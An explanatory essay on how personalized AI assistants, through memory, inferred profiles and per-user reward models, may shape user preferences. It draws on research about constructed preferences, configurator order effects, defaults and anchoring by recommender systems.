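# When personalizing an AI assistant shapes the preferences it serves

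## How assistants are personalized, and two views of what a preference is

A personalized AI assistant is a chatbot that adapts its behaviour to a user based on information about them, such as their job, diet or preferred length of answer. ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Meta AI all do some version of this, and a common selling point is that users no longer have to repeat themselves. The assumption is that users have preferences that a system can learn and then serve. Psychologists and economists have argued over that assumption since the 1970s. Firms that let buyers design their own products face the same problem, because the order of the questions and the preset options change what buyers end up wanting. With an assistant there is a further complication, because it helped shape many of the choices it learns from.

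Suppose a user opens an assistant a few times in one busy week to ask quick questions between meetings, and seems happy with short replies. The system stores the line "prefers short answers", and from then on every answer is short. The user doesn't complain, partly because the answers are fine and partly because people rarely complain about missing text they never saw. The system treats the silence as confirmation and keeps the line. Six months later, the user would probably say they like short answers. The stored line is the same whether they always liked them, found out through use that short answers suit them, or came to want them because the assistant gave them nothing else.

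### Revealed and constructed preferences

On the traditional economic reading, this user's behaviour shows a *revealed preference*, meaning one that the observer assumes existed before the choice and infers from it. Bettman, Luce and Payne (1998), in *Constructive Consumer Choice Processes*, argue that consumers often have no well-defined preference to infer. People have limited capacity to process information, so they form a preference during the choice, using whatever strategy the task calls for. This is a *constructed preference*, and a different procedure would have produced a different one. In the version reprinted in a 2006 book, Bettman and colleagues describe the traditional view as one in which each option has a utility, or subjective value, "that depends only on the option". The same assumption turns up later in the mathematics of preference learning.

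Most of the evidence that preferences are constructed comes from experiments that ask people the same question in two ways. Slovic's 1995 review, *The Construction of Preference*, describes the principle these experiments test, called procedure invariance, which is that equivalent methods of asking should rank the options in the same order. A pan balance and a sliding scale agree about which of two objects is heavier, but people's preferences often change with the method used to ask about them.

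Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic ran a well-known demonstration at the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas. One bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The other gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Each chip was worth 25 cents, and both bets had an expected gain of 9 chips. Players first chose between the bets and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. They chose each bet about equally often, yet they put the higher price on the 79-chip bet about 88% of the time. Among players who had chosen the safer bet, 87% put a higher price on the 79-chip bet.

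Economists disliked this result, and in 1979 David Grether and Charles Plott ran a series of experiments openly designed to discredit it. They worked through thirteen possible artefacts, including the possibility that the reversals arose because the original experimenters were psychologists, but the reversals persisted. Slovic favours compatibility as the explanation, meaning that an attribute counts for more when it is in the same units as the answer. People asked to name a price therefore start from the prize money and adjust too little. When experimenters replaced cash prizes with prizes such as cinema passes and restaurant dinners, the rate of reversals fell from 41% to 24%.

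The gap can be much larger than that. In a study of road safety programmes that Slovic ran with Amos Tversky and Shmuel Sattath, 67% of people chose the programme that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other groups saw the same two programmes with one number missing and filled in the value that would make them equally good. Only 4% of those answers implied a preference for the one that saved more lives. Assistants gather preferences through thumbs-up buttons, side-by-side comparisons and passing remarks, and on this evidence there is no reason to expect the three to agree.

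The finding is easy to overextend, though. In *The Construction of Preference*, a later collection with the same title as the article, Lichtenstein and Slovic present construction as something people sometimes do on the spot, with the cues at hand. Slovic ties it to decisions that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as those about careers, homes and surgery. *The Synthesis of Preference*, a reply from marketing research, goes further, granting that the field may have swung too far towards construction and holding that lasting dispositions are everywhere. For assistants, the sensible position lies between the two views and depends on the topic. A vegetarian asking for a recipe already has a settled preference about meat, but somebody who has never written a grant proposal probably has no settled view on how to lay one out, and may well get one from the assistant's first draft.

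A constructed preference isn't necessarily a mistake, either. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2018), in *Constructed Preferences, Rationality, and Choice Architecture*, point out that people who know little about their options can reasonably take hints from how those options are presented. One such hint is the default, the option people get if they don't choose another. Participants who heard that policymakers had made organ donation the default were more likely to infer that the policymakers thought donation was a good idea. Similarly, a user who always gets three-sentence answers may conclude that three sentences are enough. The assistant has then changed the user's preference by changing a belief. Whether that is harmless depends on how good the hint is, and an answer length that the system learned from one busy week is a poor hint.

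### Telling noise, discovery and construction apart

Suppose a user's ratings of short answers rise over a few months. The rise may be noise, because ratings are imperfect reports of a preference that may not have changed. This is harder to rule out than it sounds. For decades, psychologists studied choice and preference with the free-choice paradigm, in which people rate some items, choose between two they rated alike, and rate everything again. The chosen item's rating usually rises and the rejected item's falls, and researchers took this to show that choosing changes what people like.

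*Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* (Izuma and Murayama, 2013) produced the same pattern in a simulation where nobody's preferences changed. The simulation gave each item a fixed true score and added random noise to every rating. Two items that tie in the first round usually have somewhat different true scores. The simulated person tends to choose the item with the higher true score, and that item also tends to get the higher rating in the second round, when the noise is new. The choice reflects a preference that already existed. Similarly, when an assistant sees a user pick an answer style and later rate that style higher, the higher ratings alone don't show that the choice changed the user's preference.

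The simulation builds on a critique by Keith Chen and Jane Risen. In *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, Alós-Ferrer and Shi found that Chen and Risen's mathematical proof was incorrect as stated, but the worry about the design was sound enough that experimenters changed their methods. In *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) pooled 43 studies that removed the artefact, with 2,191 participants, and still found an effect of 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49). Choosing therefore seems to change preferences modestly, although it is doubtful whether this extends to choices between monetary gambles.

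In *preference discovery*, by contrast, the user already has wants but doesn't know which option suits them, and learns by trying. Different procedures should then eventually lead to the same preferences. *Preference Anomalies, Preference Elicitation and the Discovered Preference Hypothesis* (Braga and Starmer, 2005) describes the optimistic version, in which results like the casino reversals are errors that fade as people gain experience. Slovic reports some support for this version, as two teams eventually eliminated reversals in market settings by using repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. But people fined for inconsistency will become consistent whether or not they had underlying preferences to discover. Plott, the economist who had tried to discredit the casino result, later proposed the best-known form of the discovery view. *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of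 the true self* (Sugden, 2024) recounts how Kahneman rejected it.

Even if the discovery view is right, discovery can stop early. In *Preference Discovery*, Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2019) had 646 online participants spend a small budget on fictional fruits over 10 or 20 rounds. Each fruit had a fixed value between 50 and 80 points, which participants could only guess roughly until they bought it. Bread was always on sale and was worth a known 65 points. Participants switched between goods early on, then settled into steadier choices without having tried everything. Their losses from untried fruit shrank over the rounds but did not reach zero. They also grew too pessimistic about what they hadn't tried, because buying a fruit corrects an overestimate, while an underestimate keeps people from buying the fruit and learning its value.

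The experiment fixed the values in this game, so its results can't show whether real tastes work that way. They do show that stable behaviour is weak evidence that people know what they prefer. Delaney and colleagues also found that people were less likely to learn the value of goods that seldom came up, and an assistant that has stored "prefers short answers" will rarely give long ones.

Randomly assigning users to different procedures, then checking whether any difference lasts, would separate the three explanations. For example, researchers could give users either short or long answers for a month, chosen at random. If users' tastes are fixed and known and only their reports are noisy, the two groups should on average want the same thing afterwards. A difference between the groups would suggest that the procedure had an effect. Researchers could then have everyone try both lengths properly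 before choosing freely. The groups should converge if users were discovering their tastes, but stay apart if the procedure had constructed lasting new ones.

The groups may continue to differ only because people refuse to try the unfamiliar length, so the experiment has to require them to try it. Even if the gap closes, that does not prove people discovered a preference they already had, because a constructed preference might also fade once the procedure that produced it stops. To check for that, an experimenter has to change the procedure again and see whether the answers change too.

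### Four routes of personalization

How much of this matters for a given product depends on what the product stores and who writes it. In the simplest case, the user types text into a settings box, and the product saves it and adds it to the model's input in each new conversation. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, don't change. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the company's help page as of autumn 2026, calls this feature custom instructions. A user can still write a bad instruction in haste, but they know it is there.

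With memory, software picks out details from a conversation, stores them as text, and adds those that look relevant to the model's input when a new question arrives. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a 2026 announcement, describes how this process has come to depend less on cues from the user. The saved memories of 2024 relied on strong cues, such as a request to remember a trip. In 2025 OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that goes through many past chats and writes memories without a request. The 2026 version builds the whole memory system on that process. Users can read and correct a summary of the resulting memories, though OpenAI notes that the summary may omit details.

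A third route is a profile inferred from behaviour. The product logs what users ask about, which drafts they reject or how they phrase follow-ups. A model uses these logs to infer traits the user may never have stated, such as "beginner in Python" or "impatient", and later answers depend on those traits. OpenAI says on a help page about saved memories that ChatGPT uses past chats to learn about a user's interests and preferences, and that these details, unlike saved memories, can change over time. OpenAI also lists "implicit preferences" among the things memory should apply. For example, a user who mentions living near San Francisco should then get local suggestions. ChatGPT therefore combines memory with inference, and a reader couldn't tell from the wording whether "prefers short answers" records something the user said or a guess from their behaviour.

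The fourth route personalizes the assistant through training. In per-user fine-tuning, engineers train on one user's choices or writing, adjusting either the model's weights or a small add-on that the software loads for that user. Alternatively, they fit a per-user *reward model*, a learned function that scores responses by how much the user is predicted to like them. The assistant drafts several answers and returns the one with the highest score. Both methods store the preference as numbers, so the user has no written version to read and correct. OpenAI's help page doesn't describe any such training for individual ChatGPT users. Its setting "Improve the model for everyone" lets the company train on personal chats, but that training changes the model all users share.

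So ChatGPT in late 2026 offered the first three routes, with the second and third combined in one system. *A Durable Synthesis of You* (Gaertner, 2026) collects announcements from competing companies. Google introduced a "Saved info" feature for Gemini in 2024, which it pitched as a user manual designed by the user, and in 2025 let Gemini draw on past chats. Microsoft's head of AI wrote in April 2025 that Copilot "remembers not just what you said, but who you are". Meta marketed its app the same month as "built to get to know you". These advertising lines show that the products keep something about the user, but very little about how they do so.

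Gaertner describes a feature that has let Gemini users, since March 2026, paste in a summary of what another assistant had stored about them. The summary can give Gemini a line like "prefers short answers" without the week of hurried chats that produced it.

### The preference-learning formula and the feedback loop

Reward models need a rule that connects scores to choices. The standard one, usually under the name Bradley–Terry, says that the probability that user u prefers response a to response b is

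P(u prefers a to b) = σ(r_u(a) − r_u(b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here r_u(a) is the score that user u gives to response a, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead gives a response about a 73% chance, and a two-point lead about 88%. *Preference learning* in this setting means searching for the scores that make the user's recorded choices most probable. If our user took the short answer in nine comparisons out of ten, the best estimate is that short answers lead by ln 9, or about 2.2 points.

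The logistic curve allows for noise, since it lets a user sometimes pick the lower-scoring answer, but it allows for nothing else. The score r_u depends only on the user and the response, much as utility in the traditional view depends only on the option. It doesn't depend on how the question was put or what the assistant had shown the user beforehand. If the nine choices all came from rushed mornings, the model predicts the same nine-in-ten rate for a free evening, when the same person might have picked the long answer three times in four.

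Engineers can fix part of this by making the score depend on the user's message, which helps if the message shows that the user is in a hurry, or by letting the score change over time. A changing score would reflect a change in the user, but it wouldn't show whether the assistant had caused it. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) argues that most alignment research treats preferences as fixed targets outside the system, even though asking people what they want influences what they want. It proposes treating preferences as states that change under interaction. The paper is theoretical and relies on studies of people in other settings, so it gives a reason to measure the effect in assistants but doesn't estimate its size.

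Text memories don't use the formula, but they tend to rest on the same assumption. The line "prefers short answers" doesn't record when or in what circumstances the user preferred them. OpenAI's system can update some memories as time passes, such as by changing "You're going to Singapore in July" to the past tense after the trip, but this doesn't address tastes that change because of the assistant. OpenAI also tests whether the model applies stored preferences correctly, for instance by offering vegetarian dishes to a vegetarian. That test suits a vegetarian, but an assistant would also pass it by sending our user another short answer, even if its earlier answers had shaped that preference.

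This creates a loop. The assistant produces an answer that fits the user's current profile, and the user can react only to what is shown. The system records the reaction, or the lack of one, as data about the user, updates the profile, and uses it to produce the next answer. This can happen without anyone intending to influence the user. Whether a system could also score better by changing the user's tastes is a separate question for formal models.

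The loop can leave gaps in the data, and it can also change the user. Once long answers disappear, the record contains no comparisons between long and short, so the estimated lead of 2.2 points is never tested. Meanwhile, the user can get used to short answers, start asking questions that fit them, and eventually come to prefer them. An audit can check a stored memory against the chats it came from, but it can't separate these two problems, because both produce a long run of short answers and no complaints. To tell them apart, a company would have to send long answers to a random share of the users whose profiles call for short ones, give them time to get used to the change, and then let both groups choose.

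## Experiments on customers who design their own products

Many carmakers let customers build a car on a website by choosing the paint, then the wheels, then the gearshift. Marketing researchers call the website a configurator, and they call selling products that each buyer configures from a menu of attributes *mass customization*. Configurators are a good place to look for constructed preferences because a researcher can offer two groups of buyers the same options at the same prices and change only the arrangement. If buyers already know what they want, the two groups should on average order the same cars.

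### The order of the questions

*Order in Product Customization Decisions* (Levav, Heitmann and colleagues, 2010) reports three field experiments with made-to-measure suits and cars, each of which varied the order in which people encountered the product's attributes. One was a framed field experiment, in which participants do a realistic task but know they are in a study. The other two were natural field experiments, in which ordinary customers don't know they are being studied.

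Sheena Iyengar, one of the researchers, later described the work with a German carmaker in a magazine article, *A Better Choosing Experience* (Iyengar and Agrawal, 2010). In that account, the researchers varied the order of the first eight design choices, which had 144 options in total. One group started with the longest lists, 56 interior colours and 26 exterior colours, and worked down to the interior decor and the gearshift, with four options each. The other group made the same choices in reverse order. Buyers who started with the colours considered every option carefully at first, then grew tired and settled for the default. They were also less satisfied with their cars.

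Buyers had four gearshift options in both orders. The only difference was whether they reached that choice at the start or after looking through dozens of colours. *Order in Product Customization Decisions* (2008), an earlier conference version of the research, points out that order matters even when buyers can go back and change any decision.

Levav and colleagues found that the order of choices changed how likely people were to accept the default, which in turn changed the design of the suits they configured and the design and price of the cars they bought. In a 2011 *New York Times* article, John Tierney put the average price difference at more than 1,500 euros per car.

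Whether a given order of attributes raises or lowers the price of the car depends on the defaults. Suppose a share p of buyers accept the default for one attribute, which costs d, and the rest spend a on average. The average bill for that attribute is then p·d + (1 − p)·a. An order that raises p by Δp without changing d or a changes the bill by Δp × (d − a). For example, if acceptance rises from 30% to 50% and the default costs 500 euros more than the average active choice, the average bill rises by 100 euros. If the default is the cheap base version, the bill falls. The 2008 version notes that a firm could raise its revenue by setting the order and the defaults together.

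For some attributes, I think buyers probably took the default because they didn't care which option they got. If so, they lost nothing by taking it, and their choices reflect boredom more than preferences. But indifference doesn't easily explain the effect on price. A buyer who doesn't care which of four gearshifts they get should take the cheapest one, unless the saving isn't worth a minute of their time.

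Figl, Zollitsch and Lehrer (2021), in *Digital Nudging towards Acceptance of Defaults in Product Configuration*, tested the same question in a randomized experiment with 596 participants. Again, people chose defaults more often when the process began with the longest lists. But this group also found choosing easier and was more satisfied with the result, the opposite of what Iyengar and Agrawal report for the car buyers. Figl and colleagues attribute this to recency, arguing that the easy final decisions improved people's memory of the whole process and made them less sceptical of the defaults. The effect on defaults has therefore been more consistent than the effect on satisfaction. Asking users whether they are happy may fail to detect steering, since the group that took more defaults in the 2021 experiment was also more satisfied.

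### Does the effect depend on mental depletion?

The 2008 version explains the order effect with three premises. People often work out how much they like an option only when they have to decide. Working it out uses up a limited mental resource. And people treat each decision as if it were nearly the last, so they use too much of that resource early on. Buyers who start with 56 colours therefore have little left for the gearshift, and taking the default lets them stop thinking.

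The premise about a limited resource comes from research on ego depletion, the theory that self-control tires with use like a muscle. In 2016, Martin Hagger, Nikos Chatzisarantis and colleagues published a replication by 23 laboratories, with about 2,100 participants, and found an average effect close to zero. Kathleen Vohs and colleagues published another in 2021, with 36 laboratories and about 3,500 participants, and also found very little effect. Both projects used short laboratory tasks, so they don't rule out that a car buyer tires after considering 82 colours, but they remove much of the reason to believe that self-control is a limited resource.

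The order effect doesn't depend on the theory, because purchases changed when the researchers changed the order, whatever the reason. The short-sightedness premise can also hold if buyers run short of ordinary time and patience rather than a mental resource. A buyer who sets aside half an hour for the configurator and uses twenty minutes on colours will hurry through the rest, even if no mental resource has been depleted.

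The order of choices could also matter for reasons other than fatigue. *How does the order of choices affect consumer decisions?* (2012), a press summary of a study by Levav, Nicholas Reinholtz and Claire Lin, reports that the order in which people shop for a flight, a hotel and a rental car influences how they search for each one. If search habits carry over from one choice to the next, order could affect even people who aren't tired. Iyengar and Agrawal also suggest that starting with short lists helps buyers work out what they like. In that case, the group that started with long lists was affected more by a lack of practice than by fatigue. Comparing two opposite orders can't separate these explanations, because it doesn't show which group behaved differently from how buyers otherwise would have.

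The explanations lead to different predictions for an assistant. If mental fatigue is the cause, a user who accepts a default late in a long session should be more willing to question it the next morning. If people carry over a habit of not looking at the options, a night's sleep won't help much. Under all of these explanations, users should leave more of the later defaults unchanged if a setup questionnaire opens with its longest list.

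### Choosing part by part or choosing a whole

Configurators also differ in what buyers compare. Dell's website had buyers pick a processor, then the memory, then the hard drive, which is customization by attribute. Gateway had them pick one of fourteen complete notebooks, which is customization by alternative. In *Contingent Consumer Response to Self-Customization Procedures*, Valenzuela, Dhar and Zettelmeyer tested whether the two methods lead people to the same product.

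Valenzuela and colleagues asked 86 students to imagine spending a semester in Australia and to choose a travel insurance policy. The policy had three attributes: the deductible, the maximum coverage and cover for an emergency trip home. Each attribute had three levels, making 27 possible policies, and better levels cost more. Some students set each attribute separately, while others chose from the full list of 27. A policy counted as a compromise if at least two of its attributes were at the middle level. Of the students who set attributes separately, 40.5% built a compromise, against 18.4% of those who chose among whole policies. Picking at random would have produced a compromise about 26% of the time, since seven of the 27 policies qualified. Setting attributes separately therefore pushed students towards compromises, while choosing among whole policies seems to have pushed them away.

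The suggested reason is that people who see one attribute on its own face a simple trade-off between quality and price, which they can easily settle by choosing the middle level. When they see 27 complete policies at once, the middle is hard to find and there are too many trade-offs to work through. They then use a simple rule, such as taking the best coverage available, which leads to extreme choices.

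In a second study, students in Hong Kong received HK$10 and could spend between HK$4 and HK$10 of it on a real pen they had customized. Those who customized by attribute again chose compromises more often, 69.2% against 46.2% in the other group, but the difference was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The reported figures are also slightly inconsistent, because no division of the stated 48 students into two groups gives both percentages. The insurance result is the better evidence, although it comes from a hypothetical purchase by a small group of students.

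McKenzie and colleagues would question whether a preference for the middle option is a bias. They argue that people can learn something about the wider market from a menu, and that sensible inference can produce the compromise effect. A student who has never bought travel insurance may reasonably guess that the middle level suits a typical traveller. But both groups in the insurance study saw the same levels at the same prices, so the format must have changed which parts of that information they noticed or used. This is consistent with McKenzie and colleagues' emphasis on how largely blind people are to whatever they aren't attending to.

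An assistant can collect preferences by attribute, with a settings page that asks separately about length, warmth and detail, or by alternative, by asking the user to pick the better of two complete answers. If the insurance result carries over, the same person will appear to have more moderate tastes on the settings page than in the comparisons. Valenzuela and colleagues also found that people who customized by attribute thought the task was easier, were more satisfied with what they had made and were more willing to buy it. A product team would therefore have good commercial reasons to prefer the settings page, whether or not it records preferences more accurately.

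### Starting from a finished product

People usually ask an AI assistant for a draft email and then change it, rather than specifying each attribute themselves. The closest equivalent in marketing research is a configurator that starts with a ready-made product. *Product Customization via Starting Solutions* (Hildebrand, Häubl and Herrmann, 2014) compared this format, in which customers pick one of several prespecified products and then refine it, with the usual attribute-by-attribute format. Its nine studies, three of them in the field, covered shirts, cars, holidays, jewellery and financial products. Customers who began with a finished product found the task less complex, could picture using the product more vividly and were more satisfied with their choice. They also bought versions with more features, at higher prices.

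The higher prices could mean that a complete product helps people see the point of a feature they would have skipped on a list, or that people keep features simply because they were already there. Park, Jun and MacInnis (2000) give a reason to expect the second explanation to hold when a configurator starts from a fully equipped model. Removing a feature feels like losing something useful, whereas adding one to a base model feels like losing money. The researchers expected the loss of usefulness to weigh more, so people should keep more options when starting from the full model than they would add to the base model.

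Satisfaction can't show which interpretation is right, because it also depends on the default configuration. In *The Effect of Defaults and Task Difficulty on Consumer Satisfaction*, Schuhbeck and Dorner (2015) had 95 students configure notebooks and cameras for a friend. The students were told that every attribute mattered equally to the friend, so they didn't need to consult their own tastes. Some tasks started with every attribute at its worst level and others with every attribute at its best. Even with the friend's preferences fixed, the defaults affected how satisfied students were with the product, though not with the process of configuring it.

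The experiment closest to a personalized assistant is a small one about desk chairs. In *When the First Is Not the Worst*, Dieckmann, Wentzel and Mendl-Heinisch (2020) asked 121 people recruited online to configure a chair with nine attributes, each with an option already selected. Three groups started with the same chair but heard different explanations of how its options had been chosen. One group answered a few questions about their height and how much they cared about comfort, looks and price, and then heard that the manufacturer had created a starting chair from their answers. Another heard only that the manufacturer had preselected some options to make things simpler, and the third heard that the selection was random.

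People who wrongly believed the chair was personalized changed an average of 2.75 of its nine attributes, compared with 3.98 for those given a neutral explanation and 4.65 for those who thought it was random. Calling the chair personalized led people to change less of it, but part of the effect may come from the questions, which only that group answered. Spending a few minutes describing what they want in a chair might make people see any chair that follows as based on their answers.

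Dieckmann and colleagues expected the label to work by making the chair seem endorsed by the manufacturer, but perceived endorsement didn't differ significantly between the groups. McKenzie and colleagues propose a test of whether people make sensible inferences from context. The change in people's choices should match the change in their beliefs, combined with the effect those beliefs have on what they want. Beliefs about endorsement fail this test here, but the belief that the starting chair was designed to fit the participant's preferences looks more promising. On a seven-point scale, agreement with that statement averaged 5.38 in the personalized group, 4.68 in the neutral group and 3.98 in the random group. What participants were told was false, but they may have reasoned sensibly from it.

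An assistant that claims to know the user has usually stored some information about them, so the claim is not false in this way, but the user has little way to tell how far to trust it.

### When an expensive default backfires

Although defaults so far look like a reliable way to influence people's choices, preselecting the most expensive option everywhere may backfire. Schuhbeck and Dorner cite earlier research suggesting that a very expensive default makes customers suspicious of the seller's motives, so they look for reasons to refuse. Another problem appears when customers make several related choices in a row. Donkers, Dellaert and colleagues studied this problem in *Preference Dynamics in Sequential Consumer Choice with Defaults*, using three experiments and a field study of people configuring cars on a manufacturer's website.

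They start from the idea that people learn about themselves from what they choose. Someone who deliberately picks the expensive wheels may conclude that they care about quality, and then lean towards the expensive seats. Donkers and colleagues call this preference updating. A buyer who keeps expensive wheels that somebody else selected thinks less about the choice and learns less about their own tastes, so they should lean less strongly towards the expensive seats.

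This can cost the firm money, as an invented example shows. Suppose that without a default, half of buyers choose the premium wheels. They take each later upgrade 60% of the time and everyone else takes it 40% of the time, for an average of 50%. If the firm preselects the premium wheels, 70% of buyers keep them. Because these buyers made no real decision, they take each later upgrade only 50% of the time, while the 30% who refused the wheels stay at 40%. The average for each later upgrade drops to 47%. For every 100 buyers, the firm sells 20 more sets of wheels and three fewer of each later upgrade. If the wheels and the later upgrades all have the same price, the firm loses money once there are seven or more later upgrades.

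After seeing a very large price gap between a three-star and a four-star hotel, people find the next, moderate gap small and become more willing to pay it. Donkers and colleagues argue that accepting a default weakens this effect too, because the effect also depends on people thinking about what they see. Defaults should make less difference to how people keep to a budget, because money spent on the wheels is gone whether the buyer chose them or kept the default. The four studies support the main claim, that accepted defaults weaken the inferences people carry from one choice to the next.

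This complicates the worry about assistants, because a default can determine the answers users get without much changing their preferences. A user who passively accepts short answers may not come to think of themselves as someone who likes them, or at least not as readily as a user who asked for them.

### Whether buyers are finding out what they like

Itamar Simonson, a marketing scholar at Stanford, argued in 2005 that the promise of customization had been greatly exaggerated, because customers often have little insight into their own preferences. In 2008 he argued that researchers had also overstated how much people construct their preferences. He held that some preferences are inherent and can lie dormant until a person encounters a product that satisfies them. These positions are compatible, since a person can have a taste without being able to describe it.

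Simonson's objection limits what the order experiments can establish, because they measured averages across buyers and attributes. An average can shift because choices on a few unimportant attributes changed a lot, even if the choices people felt strongly about stayed the same. A buyer who needs a large boot for a wheelchair will presumably choose one whatever order the choices come in. The experiments show that some of what people bought depended on the procedure, but most of it could still have been settled beforehand.

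Nikolaus Franke, Peter Keinz and Christoph Steger found that people gain more from customized products when they know their own tastes well. If most people don't, customization would suit only a minority. In a later paper, *Mass or Only “Niche Customization”?*, Franke and Hader reply that people can learn their tastes by using the configurator.

In a pilot study, 162 business students designed a plastic wristwatch, and only 12% began with a clear idea of what they wanted. The software let them move between the face, case, strap and hands in any order and showed the watch after every change. No student went straight through the choices. Students who started with little insight into their preferences swapped design elements 118 times on average, compared with 63 for those with clear ideas, and spent 13.6 minutes designing, compared with 7.3. They were then willing to pay 85 euros for their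 watch, compared with 95 euros in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. In the later experiments, Franke and Hader used auctions in which honest bidding was the best strategy, and found that ten minutes of designing produced extra preference insight worth 43 euros on average, a gain of 66%. The gain lasted over time and was largest for people who had started with little insight.

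Franke and Hader interpret this as students discovering preferences they already had, and they may well be right. But a student who spends 15 minutes refining a blue watch might also come to like blue because of the effort they put into the watch. Only a comparison between different toolkits could rule that out.

Unlike the car experiments, the watch software let people make changes in any order and see each result immediately, which should help them discover what they prefer. An assistant could do something similar by showing a short and a long version of the same answer, but it usually sends only one, and the user has to think to ask for the other.

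### From a configurator to an assistant

A configurator offers everyone the same menu, so a researcher can look at the website and see whether it steers customers towards expensive wheels. A personalized assistant gives each user a different starting point, so there is no common version to inspect, and two users who compare theirs will each find that their own seems to suit them. The desk chair experiment suggests that people also question a starting point less when they believe it was made for them.

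People also use a configurator once. A car buyer can't try another gearshift the next week, so any effect of the order is fixed when they sign. Somebody who uses an assistant every day has hundreds of chances to notice that an answer was too short and say so. This could make the effects of a bad default much weaker than they are for cars, or stronger if each short answer makes the next one feel more normal. We can't tell which happens from one-off purchases, or from how easy it is to switch. Asking for a longer answer takes a few words and no money, but the user doesn't see the other answers the assistant could have written, whereas a car buyer can see all four gearshifts on the screen.

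The largest difference between an ordinary configurator and an AI assistant is that the configurator doesn't learn. If a buyer leaves the default gearshift alone, the carmaker simply sells them that gearshift. An assistant may treat the same inaction as information about the user. Donkers and colleagues found that people draw weaker conclusions about themselves from defaults they accepted than from options they chose. A system that counts both equally therefore infers more from an accepted default than the user would.

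Suppose a user has no strong view about length and keeps whichever length is preset 70% of the time. If a system presets short answers and treats each one the user keeps as a choice, the preference-learning formula gives short answers a lead of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 points. If the system had preset long answers, the formula would have given them the same lead.

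## Experiments in which a system tells people what they like

A configurator can steer buyers without telling them what they like, but recommender systems, which suggest films on Netflix or products on Amazon, often do tell people. For instance, they may predict that a user will give a film four stars. An assistant does so when it opens an answer with "since you like to keep things short". People who aren't sure what they like may treat such a statement as information and adjust to it. The desk chair experiment was a mild case of this. People changed less of a chair when they believed the manufacturer had fitted it to them. In nearly all of these experiments, it is hard to tell whether people came to like something more or only said they did.

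### Predicted ratings

In *Is seeing believing?* (2003), Dan Cosley and colleagues asked people to rate films they had rated before. Those who saw no predicted rating gave ratings much like their old ones. When the researchers showed an altered prediction, people's new ratings moved towards it. Users could also detect systems that manipulated predictions.

People are often unsure what they thought of a film they saw years ago, and a prediction based on their other ratings is decent evidence. In two of the three laboratory experiments in *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013), Gediminas Adomavicius and colleagues removed most of that doubt by having people rate a television programme straight after watching it. The predicted rating they were shown still acted as an anchor, a number that people start from and adjust too little. Its effect depended on how reliable people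 thought the system was, and grew roughly in proportion to how far the researchers had shifted the prediction.

Viewers who have just finished a comedy should already know how much they enjoyed it, but they may use a system's predicted rating to decide whether a mildly funny episode deserves three stars or four. In that case the prediction changes the rating they give without changing their preference. A ranked list of recommendations without numbers doesn't appear to shift later ratings, while adding predicted ratings to the list does, which fits the idea that people borrow the number. However, *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2022) reports that predicted ratings also distort economic behaviour, which confusion about a star scale doesn't easily explain. An assistant that writes "you'll like this version better" gives people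 no number to borrow, so the film results are a poor guide to how large the effect would be in conversation.

### How a recommender can overrate itself

Even if only the report moves, it can mislead the system that collects it. Let r be the rating a person would give without seeing a prediction, p the prediction on display, and k the pull, the fraction of the distance that the person moves towards the prediction. The recorded rating is then

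r + k(p − r).

Suppose a person would have given a film 3 stars, but the system shows a prediction of 4, which pulls the rating a third of the way toward it. The person enters 3.33. The prediction was wrong by a full star, but the recorded error is only 0.67, a third smaller, even though the system has learned nothing about the user. If engineers score the system by squared error, as they often do, the error drops by more than half, from 1 to 0.44.

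The same distortion can make a company keep the worse of two systems. Suppose a rival system, whose predictions users can't see, predicts 2.5 stars for the same film. Its true error is half a star, while the displayed system's is a full star. Measured against the recorded rating of 3.33, however, the rival is off by 0.83 and the displayed system by only 0.67.

Adomavicius and colleagues call this problem preference pollution. They define it as an effect of recommendations on the preferences people state after trying an item, which leaves open whether their underlying preferences change. A separate problem is that the data has gaps when users mostly rate what the system recommends. Engineers can partly correct for those gaps by weighting each rating by one divided by the chance of observing it. If users had a one in ten chance of rating a particular documentary, each rating of it counts ten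 times. But reweighting doesn't correct a polluted rating, because it leaves the rating's value unchanged.

Engineers who knew the pull could reverse the formula and recover the original 3. But the pull varies. If someone ignored the prediction and honestly entered 3, the reversed formula would "correct" their rating to 2.5. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* (2014) found such after-the-fact correction "very problematic", most likely because anchoring works differently for different users and items, and recommended avoiding the bias when collecting the ratings.

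A company can at least measure the average pull by shifting the displayed predictions at random. If some users see 4.5 stars where others see 4, and their average rating is 0.17 higher, the pull is about one third of the shift. *Reducing Recommender System Biases* (Adomavicius, 2019) used such shifts to compare seven ways of displaying ratings.

What happens when the system retrains depends on whether the person's taste has changed. Suppose the system adopts 3.33 as its new prediction and the user watches the film again. If only the reported rating had changed, the user still thinks the film is a 3, so they enter 3.11 and the predictions move back towards 3. If the user's taste had moved to 3.33, the system is now exactly right, and nobody can tell from the ratings alone that it became right by changing the user. In practice people seldom rate a film twice, so the distorted 3.33 stays in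 the data and affects predictions for similar films and similar users.

An assistant could run into the same problem by writing "here's the short version you prefer" above a thumbs-up button. Some of the approval may be a response to that sentence, but the system would count all of it as evidence that the user likes short answers.

### Questions and advertisements as hints

A system may be able to shape people's preferences without telling them what they like. In 2003, Gerald Häubl and Kyle Murray tested recommendation agents, shopping tools that ask how much a customer cares about certain attributes and then recommend products to match. In a controlled shopping experiment, they varied which attributes the tool included, and an attribute counted for more in people's purchases when the tool included it. The effect could persist when people later chose without the tool.

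That persistence makes the experiment better evidence of a changed preference than the film ratings. Shoppers had no number to copy, and they kept their new priorities in a setting without the tool. They may have sensibly inferred that the tool asked about what matters, since it was presumably designed to help people choose. But that inference can mislead them if the designer left out something important. An assistant that asks new users about tone and length, but never about how carefully it should check its facts, could leave them caring more about tone.

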